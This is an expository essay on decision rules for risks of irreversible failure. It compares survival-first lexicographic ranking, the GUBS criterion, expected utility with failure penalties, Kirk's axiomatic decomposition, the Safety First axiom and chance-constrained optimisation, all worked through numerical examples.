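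As the person walks farther upstream before crossing, the risk of drowning falls much faster than the walk lengthens. Suppose the river is ten places wide, each place is a metre long, and the person enters 30 places above the waterfall. To drown, they would have to slip downstream thirty times before making ten strokes across, which has a chance of about 1 in 30 trillion. The survival-first rule still requires them to walk the remaining 9,970 metres.

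A defender of the rule could point out that nobody can walk ten kilometres without risk. If the walk has a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal accident, the rule favours swimming after a short walk. But the choice then depends on which of two tiny risks is smaller, and the hours of walking still don't matter. Outside simple models, two options almost never have exactly equal chances of survival, so payoffs would hardly ever affect a decision.

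Treating nearly equal chances as equal, which seems an obvious remedy, can make the rankings circular. Suppose an analyst ignores survival gaps below 0.001 and compares yields instead. A slow route has a 0.9900 chance of survival and yields 60, a middling route has a 0.9894 chance and yields 70, and a fast route has a 0.9888 chance and yields 80. The middling route beats the slow one and the fast route beats the middling one, because each survival gap is only 0.0006 and the faster route yields more. But the slow route beats the fast one, because the survival gap between them is 0.0012.

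Freire and Delgado would instead allow survival and cost to trade off within limits. Under their criterion, called Goals with Utility-Based Semantics, or GUBS, the utility of a run is

u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and u(C) if it does not,

where C is the total cost of the run, u falls as the cost rises but stays between a fixed minimum and maximum, and K is a constant. If K is greater than the whole range of u, every run that succeeds is better than every run that fails, whatever their costs. Policies are different, because an agent may still accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for a lower cost.

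Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000, and another succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The survival-first rule selects the first policy. Under GUBS, the second policy can gain at most 0.89 times the range of u from its lower cost, and it loses 0.01K from its lower chance of success. If the range is 1, GUBS is certain to select the first policy when 0.01K > 0.89, or K > 89, whatever the two costs are.

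With a smaller K, which policy ranks higher depends on the shape of u. Freire and Delgado's experiments used u(C) = e^(−0.1C), which falls from 1 towards 0 as costs rise. With this function, and if failed runs accumulate cost forever, the lower-cost policy ranks higher when K is below about 80.5.

A riskier policy can beat a safer one only if its chance of success, divided by the safer policy's, is greater than K/(K + range). For B and A the ratio is 0.90/0.99, so A is sure to win if K is more than ten times the range. The same factor of ten appeared in the break-even test. K, the bonus for success, is therefore another way to express the value of failure, and someone still has to choose it.

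*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) describes a person who must reach an airport by 11 p.m. Leaving home at 11 a.m. gives a 0.999 chance of arriving in time, and leaving at 1 p.m. gives 0.998. A survival-first traveller always leaves at 11 a.m. Setting K to 499 times the range ensures that GUBS never selects a policy with less than 0.998 times the best chance of success. The traveller may then leave at either time but may not stay at home. GUBS is one of only two criteria known to allow a guarantee of this kind at any level. An ordinary penalty for failure cannot guarantee any level above zero in every problem.

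The drawback of this guarantee is that very large costs have nearly the same utility. With u(C) = e^(−0.1C), a cost of 100 already lowers utility by more than 99.99% of its range, so costs of 1,000 and a million are almost equally bad. A flatter curve only moves this problem to higher costs.

The best move can also depend on the cost already incurred. Another 10 units of cost lower the utility by 0.63 when the agent has incurred none, but by only 0.004 when it has already incurred 50. An agent that has incurred a lot of cost will therefore accept more additional cost for safety than one in the same place that has incurred little. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (2019) gives an exact method for exponential utility curves like this one, but storing the resulting policy can take a lot of memory.

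Freire and Delgado tested GUBS on a small version of the river, where crossing by the bridge cost 201. With K set at 1, the chance of success was above 0.96 for all three strengths of current. In the strongest current, however, a finite penalty and discounting each gave a higher chance of success than GUBS for the same cost. Flatter cost curves reduced this disadvantage. The results suggest that the reason to choose GUBS is its guarantee across different problems, since a well-chosen penalty can do better on a single problem.

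### The continuity axiom

The survival-first rule violates Continuity, an axiom that expected utility satisfies. Continuity requires that if someone prefers x to y and y to z, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which a lottery with chance p of x and 1 − p of z is exactly as good as y. Let x be survival with 100, y be survival with 60, and z be failure. Under the survival-first rule, the lottery is worse than y whenever p is below 1, so no such probability exists.

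Everyday behaviour, such as crossing a street to pick up $10, fits the axiom better. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, and at that figure a gain of $10 offsets a 1-in-1.42-million chance of death. A person who always put survival first would not accept any added chance of death for any amount of money.

Stefánsson's doubts about the street example apply less strongly to the evidence from wages. People in dangerous jobs often know the risk and ask to be paid for it, which is hard to reconcile with giving absolute priority to one's own survival.

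This evidence is less relevant to extinction, which nobody chooses in daily life and which would affect people who have not agreed to the risk. A planner can accept the roofer's bargain and still refuse any added chance of extinction. Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb for humanity, to maximise the chance of an acceptable future, similarly prioritises avoiding disaster, though he does not present the rule as absolute.

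Philosophers also disagree about whether rationality requires Continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* cite an earlier paper in which Hájek argued that it does not. They also cite several theories of choice that allow infinite utilities.

Preferences can still be orderly without the axiom. Nakamura credits Melvin Hausner as the first to extend expected utility to such preferences. Hausner showed in 1954 that a person who satisfies the remaining axioms acts as if each outcome had a list of utilities instead of a single one. The person compares options by the expected value of the first item on the list, and moves to the next item only if those values are equal. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* later gave a simpler derivation. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) proved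 a more general result that also covers people who cannot compare every pair of options.

The survival-first rule fits this pattern if the first utility is 1 for survival and 0 for failure, since its expected value is then the probability of survival. Hausner's theorem therefore shows that the rule is coherent, but not that survival should come first. Someone who ranked good weather first and survival second would satisfy the same axioms. Any argument for putting survival first needs another premise, and Kirk's axioms are an attempt to supply one.

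### Catastrophe and ruin

Chichilnisky (2000), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks*, argued that the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern are unsuitable for unlikely events with major, irreversible consequences, because they make choices too insensitive to such events. Under her alternative axioms, the score for each choice combines ordinary expected utility with a term for extreme events. For asteroid impacts, this amounts to maximising expected utility while limiting the loss in the worst case.

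This supports giving catastrophes extra weight, but not absolute priority, because an agent adds an extra term to expected utility and can trade one for the other. The extra term may also fail to distinguish between two risky options. In a simple version, it is the utility of the worst possible outcome. Failure is possible under both A and B, so the term is the same for each, and expected utility decides between them.

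Another defence concerns repeated risks. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argued that cost-benefit analysis suits losses from which people can recover, but not ruin. A small risk of ruin may look acceptable each time, but someone who keeps taking it is almost certain to be ruined eventually. Taleb and colleagues reserve their strictest rule for harm that could spread across the world, such as harm from genetically modified crops. They don't apply it to small-scale nuclear power, where they expect the damage from an accident to stay local.

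For example, suppose a gambler bets everything on each round, with a 60% chance of doubling the money and a 40% chance of losing it all. Expected wealth grows by 20% per round, so after twenty rounds it is about 38 times the starting amount. But the chance of having any money left by then is about 1 in 27,000. All of the expected wealth comes from that one case, in which the gambler has over a million times the original stake.

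The example is a strong argument against maximising expected money, but expected utility can take account of ruin. If each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, losing everything is infinitely bad, and the best plan is to stake a fifth of one's money each round. A gambler who follows this plan never goes bankrupt, provided money is infinitely divisible, and needs no separate rule about survival. If F is finite, an agent might accept some chance of ruin, but only where the gain justifies it.

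Taleb and colleagues are right that judging risks one at a time can mislead. Taking a one-in-a-million chance of death every day for fifty years gives a 1.8% chance of dying from it. This is a reason to compare whole strategies, as the survival curve does, and it applies under either rule. But repetition alone doesn't justify giving survival absolute priority. Without a time limit, the survival-first rule can't rank strategies with constant positive hazards, because all of them are certain to fail eventually.

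### Very small probabilities

Tiny risks remain a problem even without the survival-first rule. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks attractive, since it offers ten times as much life for a slightly lower chance of success. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

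Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of choice has one of three uncomfortable implications. They consider a series of tickets that starts with a sure good, where each later ticket offers a much larger prize at a slightly lower probability. A reckless theory implies that every trade along the series is worth making, and so that it is worth giving up the sure good for a minute chance of something enormous. A timid theory implies that at some point a tiny loss of probability is not worth accepting, however large the prize becomes. Any other theory implies that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is worse than the first, which violates transitivity, the principle that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.

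Expected utility is reckless if utility is proportional to years of life. If utility has an upper limit, as in GUBS, expected utility is timid, because multiplying the years by ten eventually adds almost no utility. If a ticket that doesn't work counts as failure, the survival-first rule is also timid, since it rejects even the first trade. The preferences of the analyst who ignored survival gaps below 0.001 are not transitive.

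The survival-first rule also requires sacrificing everything else for even the smallest gain in the chance of survival. It would require a policy that lowered the chance of extinction by one in 10^15 and left everyone poor forever. A very low but finite F can have the same effect. If failure is worth −10^20, lowering its chance by one in 10^15 is worth 100,000 units, which may be more than prosperity is worth.

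Ignoring all probabilities below some limit would avoid these demands, but small risks add up. A million independent one-in-a-million risks give a 63% chance of at least one disaster. So the limit would have to apply to a strategy's total risk, and the analyst would still have to choose it.

Ranking survival first is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can measure a difference of one in 10^15 in the chance of extinction. The ranking of two policies whose risks are that close would depend mostly on errors in the estimates. With a finite F, those errors matter only when the errors times F are comparable to the difference in payoffs.

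## Whether the survival-first rule can be derived from axioms

Hausner's theorem shows that a person can rank survival first without contradiction, but it gives no reason to do so. Kirk's *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (February 2026) claims to supply one, arguing that a ranking must compare survival first unless it relies on invented payoffs after failure. The rule would then follow from the requirements of a sound comparison rather than from an extreme taste for safety. As of June 2026, the economics index RePEc listed no work citing the paper, and no reply seems to have appeared.

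### Kirk's decomposition

Kirk describes each strategy by its survival curve, S = (S_1, S_2, S_3, ...), which has one probability for each date, and by its surviving payoff, U. The paper calls these continuation and performance.

The analyst compares the two strategies' survival curves date by date. The strategy with the higher probability of survival at the first date where the curves differ ranks higher, regardless of later dates. The analyst uses U only if the curves agree at every date. Options A and B have one date each, so A ranks higher, with a survival probability of 0.99 against B's 0.90.

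Kirk offers three axioms for any ranking of strategies. In the statements below, σ and τ are two strategies.

- Completion invariance: the ranking does not change with the value placed on failure. If σ ranks above τ when failure is worth F, it also does when failure is worth any other number.
- Survival locality: the ranking depends only on histories in which the process survives. If every history h has the same probability under both strategies given survival, so that P_σ(h | survival) = P_τ(h | survival), then σ and τ rank equal.
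- Local expected-utility coherence: among equally safe strategies, payoffs decide. If S(σ) = S(τ), then σ ranks at least as high as τ exactly when U(σ) ≥ U(τ).

None of these puts survival ahead of payoffs. Kirk nevertheless claims that every ranking that satisfies all three must do so.

### What the three axioms imply

Survival locality contradicts the rule that Kirk wants to derive from it. Suppose an option A* yields 60 if it survives, as A does, but survives with probability 0.90 instead of 0.99. The surviving histories of A and A* are identical, so survival locality ranks the two options equally, but the survival-first rule ranks A above A*.

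Taken literally, the axioms lead to a rule that ignores safety. Survival locality ranks A and A* equally. Local coherence ranks B above A*, because both survive with probability 0.90 and B yields 100 instead of 60, so B also ranks above A. The same two steps rank B below an option that yields 101 but survives only one time in a million.

Kirk presumably didn't intend this, and the natural fix is to apply survival locality only to strategies with equal survival curves. But that makes the axiom redundant, because strategies with equal curves and identical surviving histories also have equal surviving payoffs, so local coherence already ranks them equal. The two remaining axioms determine how equally safe strategies compare and keep F out of the ranking, but they don't determine the choice between A and B.

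Ranking strategies by the probability of survival multiplied by the surviving payoff satisfies the repaired axioms. F is not in the formula, so changing F can't change the ranking, and when two strategies are equally safe, the one with the higher payoff ranks higher. A scores 59.4 and B scores 90, so B's higher payoff outweighs a survival probability nine percentage points lower, which is what the theorem was supposed to exclude.

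Other formulas also satisfy the axioms. If the score is the surviving payoff minus 1,000 times the probability of failure, A gets 60 − 10 = 50 and B gets 100 − 100 = 0. If the multiplier is 100, A gets 59 and B gets 90. The axioms permit either multiplier, so they don't determine how much payoff a percentage point of survival is worth, or whether survival should be traded for payoff at all.

Kirk could fairly reply that all of these formulas contain an implicit value for failure. The probability of survival times the payoff is the expected payoff with failure valued at zero, and the 1,000 is a penalty. But completion invariance doesn't exclude these formulas, because it only requires that the ranking stay the same when the analyst changes F. To exclude an implicit value of zero, Kirk needs another requirement, which the paper includes.

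### Shifting and rescaling the payoffs

Kirk also requires the ranking to stay the same when αu + β replaces every yearly payoff u, for any positive α and any constant β. This resembles the shift check, in which the analyst adds a constant to the surviving payoffs but leaves the value of failure unchanged.

Multiplying the chance of survival by the payoff fails the test, because adding 1,000 to both surviving payoffs puts A ahead. The penalty formula with a multiplier of 1,000 passes when the analyst adds a constant to both payoffs but fails when the analyst rescales them. If both payoffs are a hundred times larger, A scores 6,000 − 10 = 5,990 and B scores 10,000 − 100 = 9,900, which reverses the original order and puts B ahead.

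Suppose a rule uses only survival probabilities and surviving payoffs. By choosing α and β, an analyst can turn the payoffs 60 and 100 into 60 and 60.01, or into 60 and a million, and the requirement says the rule must rank A and B the same way in every case. The size of B's payoff advantage therefore can't affect the ranking, so no rule of this kind can trade survival against payoff at a finite rate.

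This part of Kirk's case is sound, but it doesn't establish which of the two takes priority. A payoff-first rule, which ranks by surviving payoff and uses survival only to break ties, satisfies every condition so far. So does a cap that ranks all options with at most a 5% risk above all others, and ranks by surviving payoff within each group.

| Rule | Chooses | Satisfies the repaired axioms | Passes the payoff test |
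|---|---|---|---|
| Survival first | A | Yes | Yes |
| Survival × surviving payoff | B | Yes | No |
| Payoff first | B | Yes | Yes |
| 5% cap, then payoff | A | Yes | Yes |

Hardly anyone would defend the payoff-first rule, under which a slightly higher payoff justifies near-certain failure. But Kirk can exclude it only by assuming that survival matters more than payoff, and the theorem was meant to make that assumption unnecessary.

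Expected-utility theorists would also reject the payoff test, since their objection to the shift check applies to it as well.

### Kirk's impossibility results

Two further propositions in the paper are supposed to show that scoring strategies with a single number cannot adequately account for irreversible failure unless the scoring approaches the survival-first rule.

Proposition 4 requires the score to rise whenever survival is better, to give a ranking that passes the payoff test, and to be continuous, meaning that tiny changes in survival and payoff never make it jump. The survival condition applies whatever the payoffs are, so it already gives survival priority over payoffs. The proposition therefore can't count as an argument for that priority.

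Proposition 5 is about a sequence of scores V^1, V^2, V^3 and so on. Its third premise is that for every gap ε there is some point in the sequence after which the safer of two strategies always scores higher, provided their survival curves differ by no more than ε at any date. The conclusion is the same statement with Δ in place of ε, so the proof only applies the premise with ε = Δ. It doesn't use payoff invariance or continuity.

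Kirk's "vanishing-gap" priority premise covers all differences in survival probability, not only the tiny ones its name suggests. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so with ε = 1, every score in the sequence from some point on puts survival first for every pair of strategies.

A continuous score that always puts survival first can't use payoffs even to break ties, and this result doesn't depend on the payoff test. Suppose two options both survive with probability 0.90, and one yields 60 and the other 100. If the survival probability of the option yielding 60 rises to 0.91, 0.901, or even 0.9001, the score must rank it above the option yielding 100. Because the score is continuous, it can't drop suddenly as that probability returns to 0.90, so the option yielding 60 must still score at least as high as the other. Breaking the tie by payoff would require it to score lower.

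Giving up continuity is not enough to rescue the score. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, recall the standard result that no single number can represent a lexicographic order of this kind. Each level of survival would need its own stretch of the number line, to leave room for better and worse payoffs at that level. Every stretch contains a fraction, and there are more possible probabilities than fractions. (The difficulty arises only with a continuous range of probabilities. For a finite list of strategies, a large enough penalty gives every option a suitable number.)

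Anyone who already puts survival first therefore has a good reason to keep two numbers instead of one, but Kirk acknowledges that others can coherently use a single score. Kirk presents a trilemma in which a score that responds to payoffs must give up the payoff test, continuity or the priority of survival when differences in survival are very small. Kirk lists alternatives that each give up one of these and calls them coherent. Exponential and bounded utilities, such as the one in GUBS, fail the payoff test, some other criteria are discontinuous, and rules with thresholds, such as a cap, ignore small differences in survival. Kirk does not claim that the decomposition is better than any of these, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a sound evaluation must take the survival-first form.

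### Reading the survival curve date by date

The order in which Kirk compares dates causes a separate problem. Suppose there are two new options, C and D, unrelated to the C and D of the break-even test. Option C carries a 2% risk of failure in the first year and none after that. Option D carries a 1% risk in the first year and 5% in every later year.

| Probability of having survived | Option C | Option D |
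|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| Year 2 | 0.980 | 0.941 |
| Year 5 | 0.980 | 0.806 |
| Year 10 | 0.980 | 0.624 |
| For ever | 0.980 | 0 |

The curves differ in the first year, when D is ahead by one percentage point, so Kirk's rule picks D. D's chance of lasting ten years is 0.99 × 0.95^9, or about 62%, against 98% for C. Although the rule is meant to protect survival, it would still pick D if D's later risk were 99% a year, which would leave D less than a 1% chance of reaching the end of the second year.

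The choice also depends on how often the analyst records survival. With one entry every ten years, the first comparison is between 0.98 and 0.62, and the same rule picks C, even though the two options are unchanged.

The example also contradicts Kirk's Theorem 3, according to which expected payoffs with a penalty for failure lead to the same ranking as the decomposition once the penalty is large enough. The penalty M multiplies a measure of failure risk, L, which is a weighted sum of the probabilities of having failed by each date. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on,

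L = (1 − S_1)/2 + (1 − S_2)/4 + (1 − S_3)/8 + ...

For C, the probability of having failed is 0.02 at every date and the weights add up to 1, so L is 0.02. For D, L is 1 − (0.5 × 0.99)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.95) = 1 − 0.495/0.525, or about 0.057. The penalty is therefore 0.02M for C and 0.057M for D. If D's payoff is higher by 100, C ranks above D once M exceeds about 2,700, and its lead grows with M, even though the decomposition ranks D higher.

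The theorem still fails with different weights. If each year's weight is a fixed fraction of the previous year's, D has the lower L only when that fraction is below about 0.17. Even then, for any fixed fraction above zero, the contradiction returns if D's first-year advantage is small enough.

An analyst could fix the order in several ways. One is to rank a strategy as safer only if its survival curve is at least as high at every date and higher at some date. Kirk's own definition of monotonicity in survival takes this form. This rule leaves C and D unranked because their curves cross. Another is to rank by L first and use payoffs only to break ties. This ranks C higher with the weights above, but someone has to choose the weights, and so decide how much worse an early failure is than a late one. The analyst could also compare survival at a single horizon, which ranks C higher for any horizon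 of two years or more and D higher for a one-year horizon.

### A penalty in the companion paper

The related paper *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (Kirk, 2025) reaches a survival-first conclusion by a more conventional route. In its model, one party extracts value from another that cannot leave, as when a powerful state demands tribute from a client state. Heavy demands weaken the client, and if its stability falls below a minimum, the relationship ends for good.

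Kirk assumes that the payoff in each period lies between −ū and ū, that the stronger party always has a safe action with no risk of collapse, and that every unsafe action carries a risk of at least p*, a fixed number above zero. Collapse costs the stronger party a penalty M. In the current period, an unsafe action is therefore worth at most ū − M × p*, and the safe action is worth at least −ū. If M exceeds 2ū/p*, no unsafe action can be worthwhile. With ū at 10 and p* at 1%, the threshold is 2,000.

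That calculation covers one period, but an unsafe action might also raise later payoffs. A cautious bound has to include those gains, which multiplies the threshold by 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the value of a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. At δ = 0.95, the threshold becomes 40,000, which is still finite, so the theorem's conclusion holds.

The proof is valid, but its priority on survival comes from the penalty for collapse. Suppose the powerful state can either take 100 now and cause a collapse, or take 4 at the end of every year forever, which is worth 80 at a discount rate of 5%. With no penalty, causing the collapse has the higher payoff. With a penalty above 20, taking 4 a year does, and Kirk describes collapse as irrational only when the loss is large enough. This is ordinary expected-payoff reasoning with a low value assigned to failure. The theorem also doesn't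 apply to A and B, because neither is safe.

### Theorems that assume the priority openly

Other theorems do establish the survival-first rule, but each has an axiom that explicitly gives survival priority. Shakerinava and colleagues start from the axioms of expected utility and drop Continuity for one outcome, which they treat as infinitely bad. They replace it with an axiom called Safety First, which says that any lottery with a chance of the bad outcome, however small, is worse than any lottery with no chance of it.

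Safety First alone doesn't rank A above B, since both carry some risk, but the ranking follows once we add Independence. Both options fail at least 1% of the time, so we can split each into a 1% chance of failure and a 99% chance of something else. For A, the other 99% is a certain 60. For B, it is a gamble with a 1 in 11 chance of failure and a 10 in 11 chance of 100, because 0.99 × 1/11 = 0.09 and 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.90. Safety First ranks the certain 60 above the gamble. By Independence, adding the same 1% chance of failure to both sides can't reverse this ranking, so A ranks above B.

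Someone who values failure at the break-even −340 would be indifferent between that gamble and the certain 60. Safety First requires rejecting the gamble, and would do so even if the chance of failure were one in a trillion and the prize a million. Anyone who finds that unreasonable has a reason to reject the axiom.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that these assumptions hold exactly when a pair of scores represents the ranking. Failure has the scores −1 and 0, and a safe outcome has the scores 0 and its ordinary utility. Averaging gives A the pair (−0.01, 59.4) and B the pair (−0.10, 90). A ranks above B because its survival score is higher, and the payoff scores are not compared.

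The pair of scores also shows that completion invariance holds when survival comes first. An analyst can add any multiple of the survival score to the payoff score without changing the ranking. For example, adding 1,000 times the survival score changes payoff scores of 59.4 and 90 to 49.4 and −10, which are the expected payoffs when failure is worth −1,000. The ranking stays the same because payoff scores matter only when survival is equal, and in that case the failure value cancels. A person who puts survival first can therefore ignore F. Kirk tries to infer the converse, that a person who ignores F must put survival first, but the payoff-first rule is a counterexample.

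Another axiom, Memorylessness, brings in time by requiring that past events not affect preferences about what comes next. In the resulting formula, a failure after fifty good years is exactly as bad as an immediate one. The survival score therefore depends on the total risk over the horizon. It favours C over D for any horizon of two years or more, and avoids the problem with Kirk's date-by-date order. But over an endless future it still can't distinguish between strategies with constant hazards.

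Discounting the survival score would distinguish between those strategies. Shakerinava and colleagues assume that every score is discounted when they prove that one fixed policy can be best from every starting state. If a failure counts for half as much with each year of delay, the survival score equals −L, which is −0.02 for C and −0.057 for D. The rule then no longer treats all failures alike, because a late failure counts as less bad than an early one.

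They wrote with AI safety in mind, where a designer might rank keeping a system inside a sealed test environment above anything else it could achieve. They also say that such rankings suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such objectives may be uncommon in practice.

*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg 2009) contains an earlier result with the same structure. It concerns outcomes of infinite value, such as salvation in Pascal's wager, and assumes as an axiom that even the slightest chance of such an outcome is better than any lottery over ordinary outcomes. Reversing the order of preference turns the infinite good into an infinite evil, so the theorem also covers failure. The theorem allows several levels of value, as in Herzberg's example of a commander who would risk all supplies to save soldiers and nearly everything to win the war.

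One version of the theorem allows a person to have no view on how some options compare. The axiom still requires this person to prefer the option with the higher chance of the infinite good, whatever else the two options offer. The priority of the infinite good therefore comes from that axiom alone.

### Leaving the options unranked

Kirk's starting point, that different completions can give different rankings, doesn't depend on the failed derivation. Kirk is also right that a strategy's survival curve doesn't depend on payoffs, though payoffs may affect which strategy people choose. Engineers can therefore estimate the curves before anyone has agreed on what failure is worth.

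Kirk's claim that ordinary expected utility applies again when strategies are equally likely to survive needs a small qualification, because the result concerns expected payoffs given survival. Ranking strategies by these payoffs gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary expected payoffs if failure comes before any payoff, as with A and B. The order may differ if failed runs earn or spend something first, as with the two planning policies that each succeed one time in three.

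If the model doesn't settle F, another response is to leave some pairs of options unranked. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, shows that someone who cannot compare every pair of options but satisfies the other standard axioms acts as if they had a set of utility functions instead of one. They rank one option above another only when all the functions in the set agree.

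To apply this to failure, let the set contain one utility function for every possible value of F. The order of A and B reverses at F = −340, so the two options remain unranked. If two options are equally safe, F cancels and the ranking depends only on the payoffs. The resulting ranking satisfies completion invariance, the repaired locality axiom and local coherence. It also passes the payoff test, because adding a constant to the surviving payoffs has the same effect as lowering F by that amount, and the set already contains a function for every F. It keeps Independence and Continuity, which the survival-first rule cannot do. The only requirement it drops is that every pair of options be ranked.

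An analyst who takes Kirk's worry about invented payoffs seriously could therefore equally decline to rank A and B. This won't satisfy anyone who has to choose between them, but modest judgements about failure can settle many comparisons. If everyone agrees that failure is no better than the worst payoff a survivor could get, then an option that is safer and has a better payoff for survivors ranks above its rival for every remaining value of F. To rank A and B, people must also agree on whether F is above or below −340.

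## Capping the probability of failure

People who can't agree on whether failure is worth more or less than −340 may still agree that a 10% chance of it is too high. Capping the probability of failure requires only the second kind of agreement, because the analyst then chooses the option with the best payoff among those within the limit. Under a 5% cap, the analyst chooses option A. A 0.5% cap rules out both A and B, because even A has a 1% chance of failure.

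If every option exceeds the cap, the rule can't be used to choose between them. Someone who still has to choose can take the option with the lowest risk of failure, which means following the survival-first rule for that decision. They could instead raise the cap until an option passes, but a cap that is raised whenever it gets in the way does little to limit risk.

### Safety-first and chance constraints

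The idea has roots in finance. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors should above all avoid disaster, meaning a result below some level d that they set in advance. Roy's safety-first criterion minimises the probability of disaster. If an investor knows only the average result m and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely results spread, then an old theorem by Chebyshev guarantees that

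probability of disaster ≤ σ²/(m − d)².

The investor therefore picks the portfolio with the largest (m − d)/σ. Suppose disaster means ending below 80. A portfolio with an average of 110 and a standard deviation of 10 has a ratio of 3, and one with an average of 130 and a standard deviation of 20 has a ratio of 2.5. Roy's investor therefore picks the first.

Roy's criterion makes the risk as small as possible. A chance constraint only keeps it below a limit. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, states the investor's problem as

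maximise E(W) subject to Pr(W < s) ≤ α,

where W is final wealth, s is the level needed to survive and α is the highest acceptable probability of ruin. If both portfolios follow a bell curve, they end below 80 with probabilities of about 0.13% and 0.62%. A 1% cap allows both, so this investor takes the second portfolio for its higher average.

For strategies that unfold over many steps, the corresponding model is a constrained Markov decision process. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, look for the policy π that

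maximises E[Σ γ^t r₀(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t r₁(s_t, a_t)] ≥ c.

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, r₀ is the ordinary reward, r₁ is a second reward that tracks some requirement, and γ is a discount factor below 1. To cap the probability of failure at 5%, let r₁ be −1 at the step where the process fails and 0 at every other step, and set c to −0.05.

Discounting makes this cap looser than it appears. With γ at 0.95, a failure at step 20 counts as 0.36 of a failure, so the constraint would accept a strategy with an almost 14% chance of failing at that step. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, object more generally that these models limit an expected cost rather than a probability. But an irreversible failure can happen only once, so without discounting, the expected number of failures equals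 the probability of failure.

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, keeps the discounting but uses it to overestimate the probability of failure. The agent incurs a cost of 1 − γ at every step until it reaches its goal, so a run that never reaches it has a total discounted cost of exactly 1. Slow successes also add cost, which makes the expected total higher than the true probability of failure. Any policy that keeps this total under the cap therefore keeps the true probability under it too. Otsubo wanted a cap because criteria that put success first, such as S3P and MCMP, can be overly conservative.

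### The price that a cap implies

A cap looks like a way to avoid putting a value on failure, but it usually implies one. Paternain and colleagues compare the capped problem with an ordinary one that has no limit and maximises

V₀(π) + λ(V₁(π) − c),

where V₀ and V₁ are the two expected totals. The multiplier λ is a price, the amount of payoff charged per unit of failure probability. They prove that the right λ gives the same best value as the cap under three conditions. The rewards must be bounded, some policy must meet the requirement with room to spare, and policies must be free to randomise.

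If the chooser draws lots, taking B with probability q and A otherwise, the chance of failure is 0.01 + 0.09q, so a 5% cap limits q to 4/9. If failure counts as 0, moving from A to B adds 30.6 to the expected payoff and 0.09 to the chance of failure, so λ is 30.6/0.09 = 340. The cap therefore implies a value of −340 for failure, at which A and B have equal expected payoffs. If failure counted as −100 at the start, λ would be 240 and the implied value would still be −340.

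Option C from the break-even test, which survives with probability 0.96 and then yields 80, makes the price depend on the cap.

| Cap | Choice without lots | Choice with lots | Implied failure value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | None | None |
| 3% | A | A (1/3) or C (2/3) | −580 |
| 5% | C | C (5/6) or B (1/6) | −220 |
| 15% | B | B | 0, as first assumed |

Few boards would choose a strategy by lot when the firm's survival is at stake. Without lots, caps and penalties correspond less closely. When only A and B are available, a 5% cap selects A, but so does every penalty above 340. The cap therefore implies only that failure is worth less than −340.

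A cap can also select an option that no penalty for failure would select. Option D of the break-even test survives with probability 0.98 and yields 62. It is not the best option at any failure value, yet a 3% cap on all four options selects it. Arzac found the same with three portfolios that have ruin probabilities of 35%, 55% and 75% and average wealth of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. A 60% cap selects the middle one, although an even gamble between the other two has the same 55% risk and a higher average of 1.005. Arzac advises working out the best payoff at every level of risk, discarding portfolios like the middle one, and only then choosing among the rest.

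A penalty can also fail to match the cap when the planner is unsure of the probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a probability is known only to lie within a range and the planner guards against the worst case. The best value under a penalty then differs from the best value under the cap, and the two are equal only when the range shrinks to a single number.

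A more serious problem is that the same cap implies different values for failure in different decisions. Someone who always applies a 5% cap rejects B even if its payoff without failure rises to 10,000, which makes sense only if failure is worth less than about −99,000. The same person would give up A for an option with a 4% risk of failure and a payoff of 63 otherwise, which makes sense only if failure is worth more than −36.

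No single failure value fits both choices, and Arzac points out that a fixed cap violates both Continuity and Independence. To see the conflict with Independence, suppose there is a 60% chance that the choice between A and B never comes up and the person receives 60. The plan "take B if the choice comes up" has a total risk of 4%, which is within the cap, and it has the better payoff. But if the choice does come up, B's risk is 10%, which is above the cap, so the person can't follow the plan without breaking their own rule.

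The case for caps is mostly practical. A penalty doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety, as Ono and colleagues note, and an engineer can find the penalty that gives a 5% chance of failure only by solving the problem first. Most people also find it easier to specify a cap of "no more than 5%" than a penalty of "−220", and an outsider can check the cap more easily.

### Near the limit and below it

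A 5% cap rules out an option with a 5.1% risk of failure, whatever its benefits, and treats a 4.9% risk as no worse than a 0.1% risk. Hardly any estimates are accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, so decisions near the cap depend on estimation error, and anyone who wants a project to go ahead has a reason to understate its risk.

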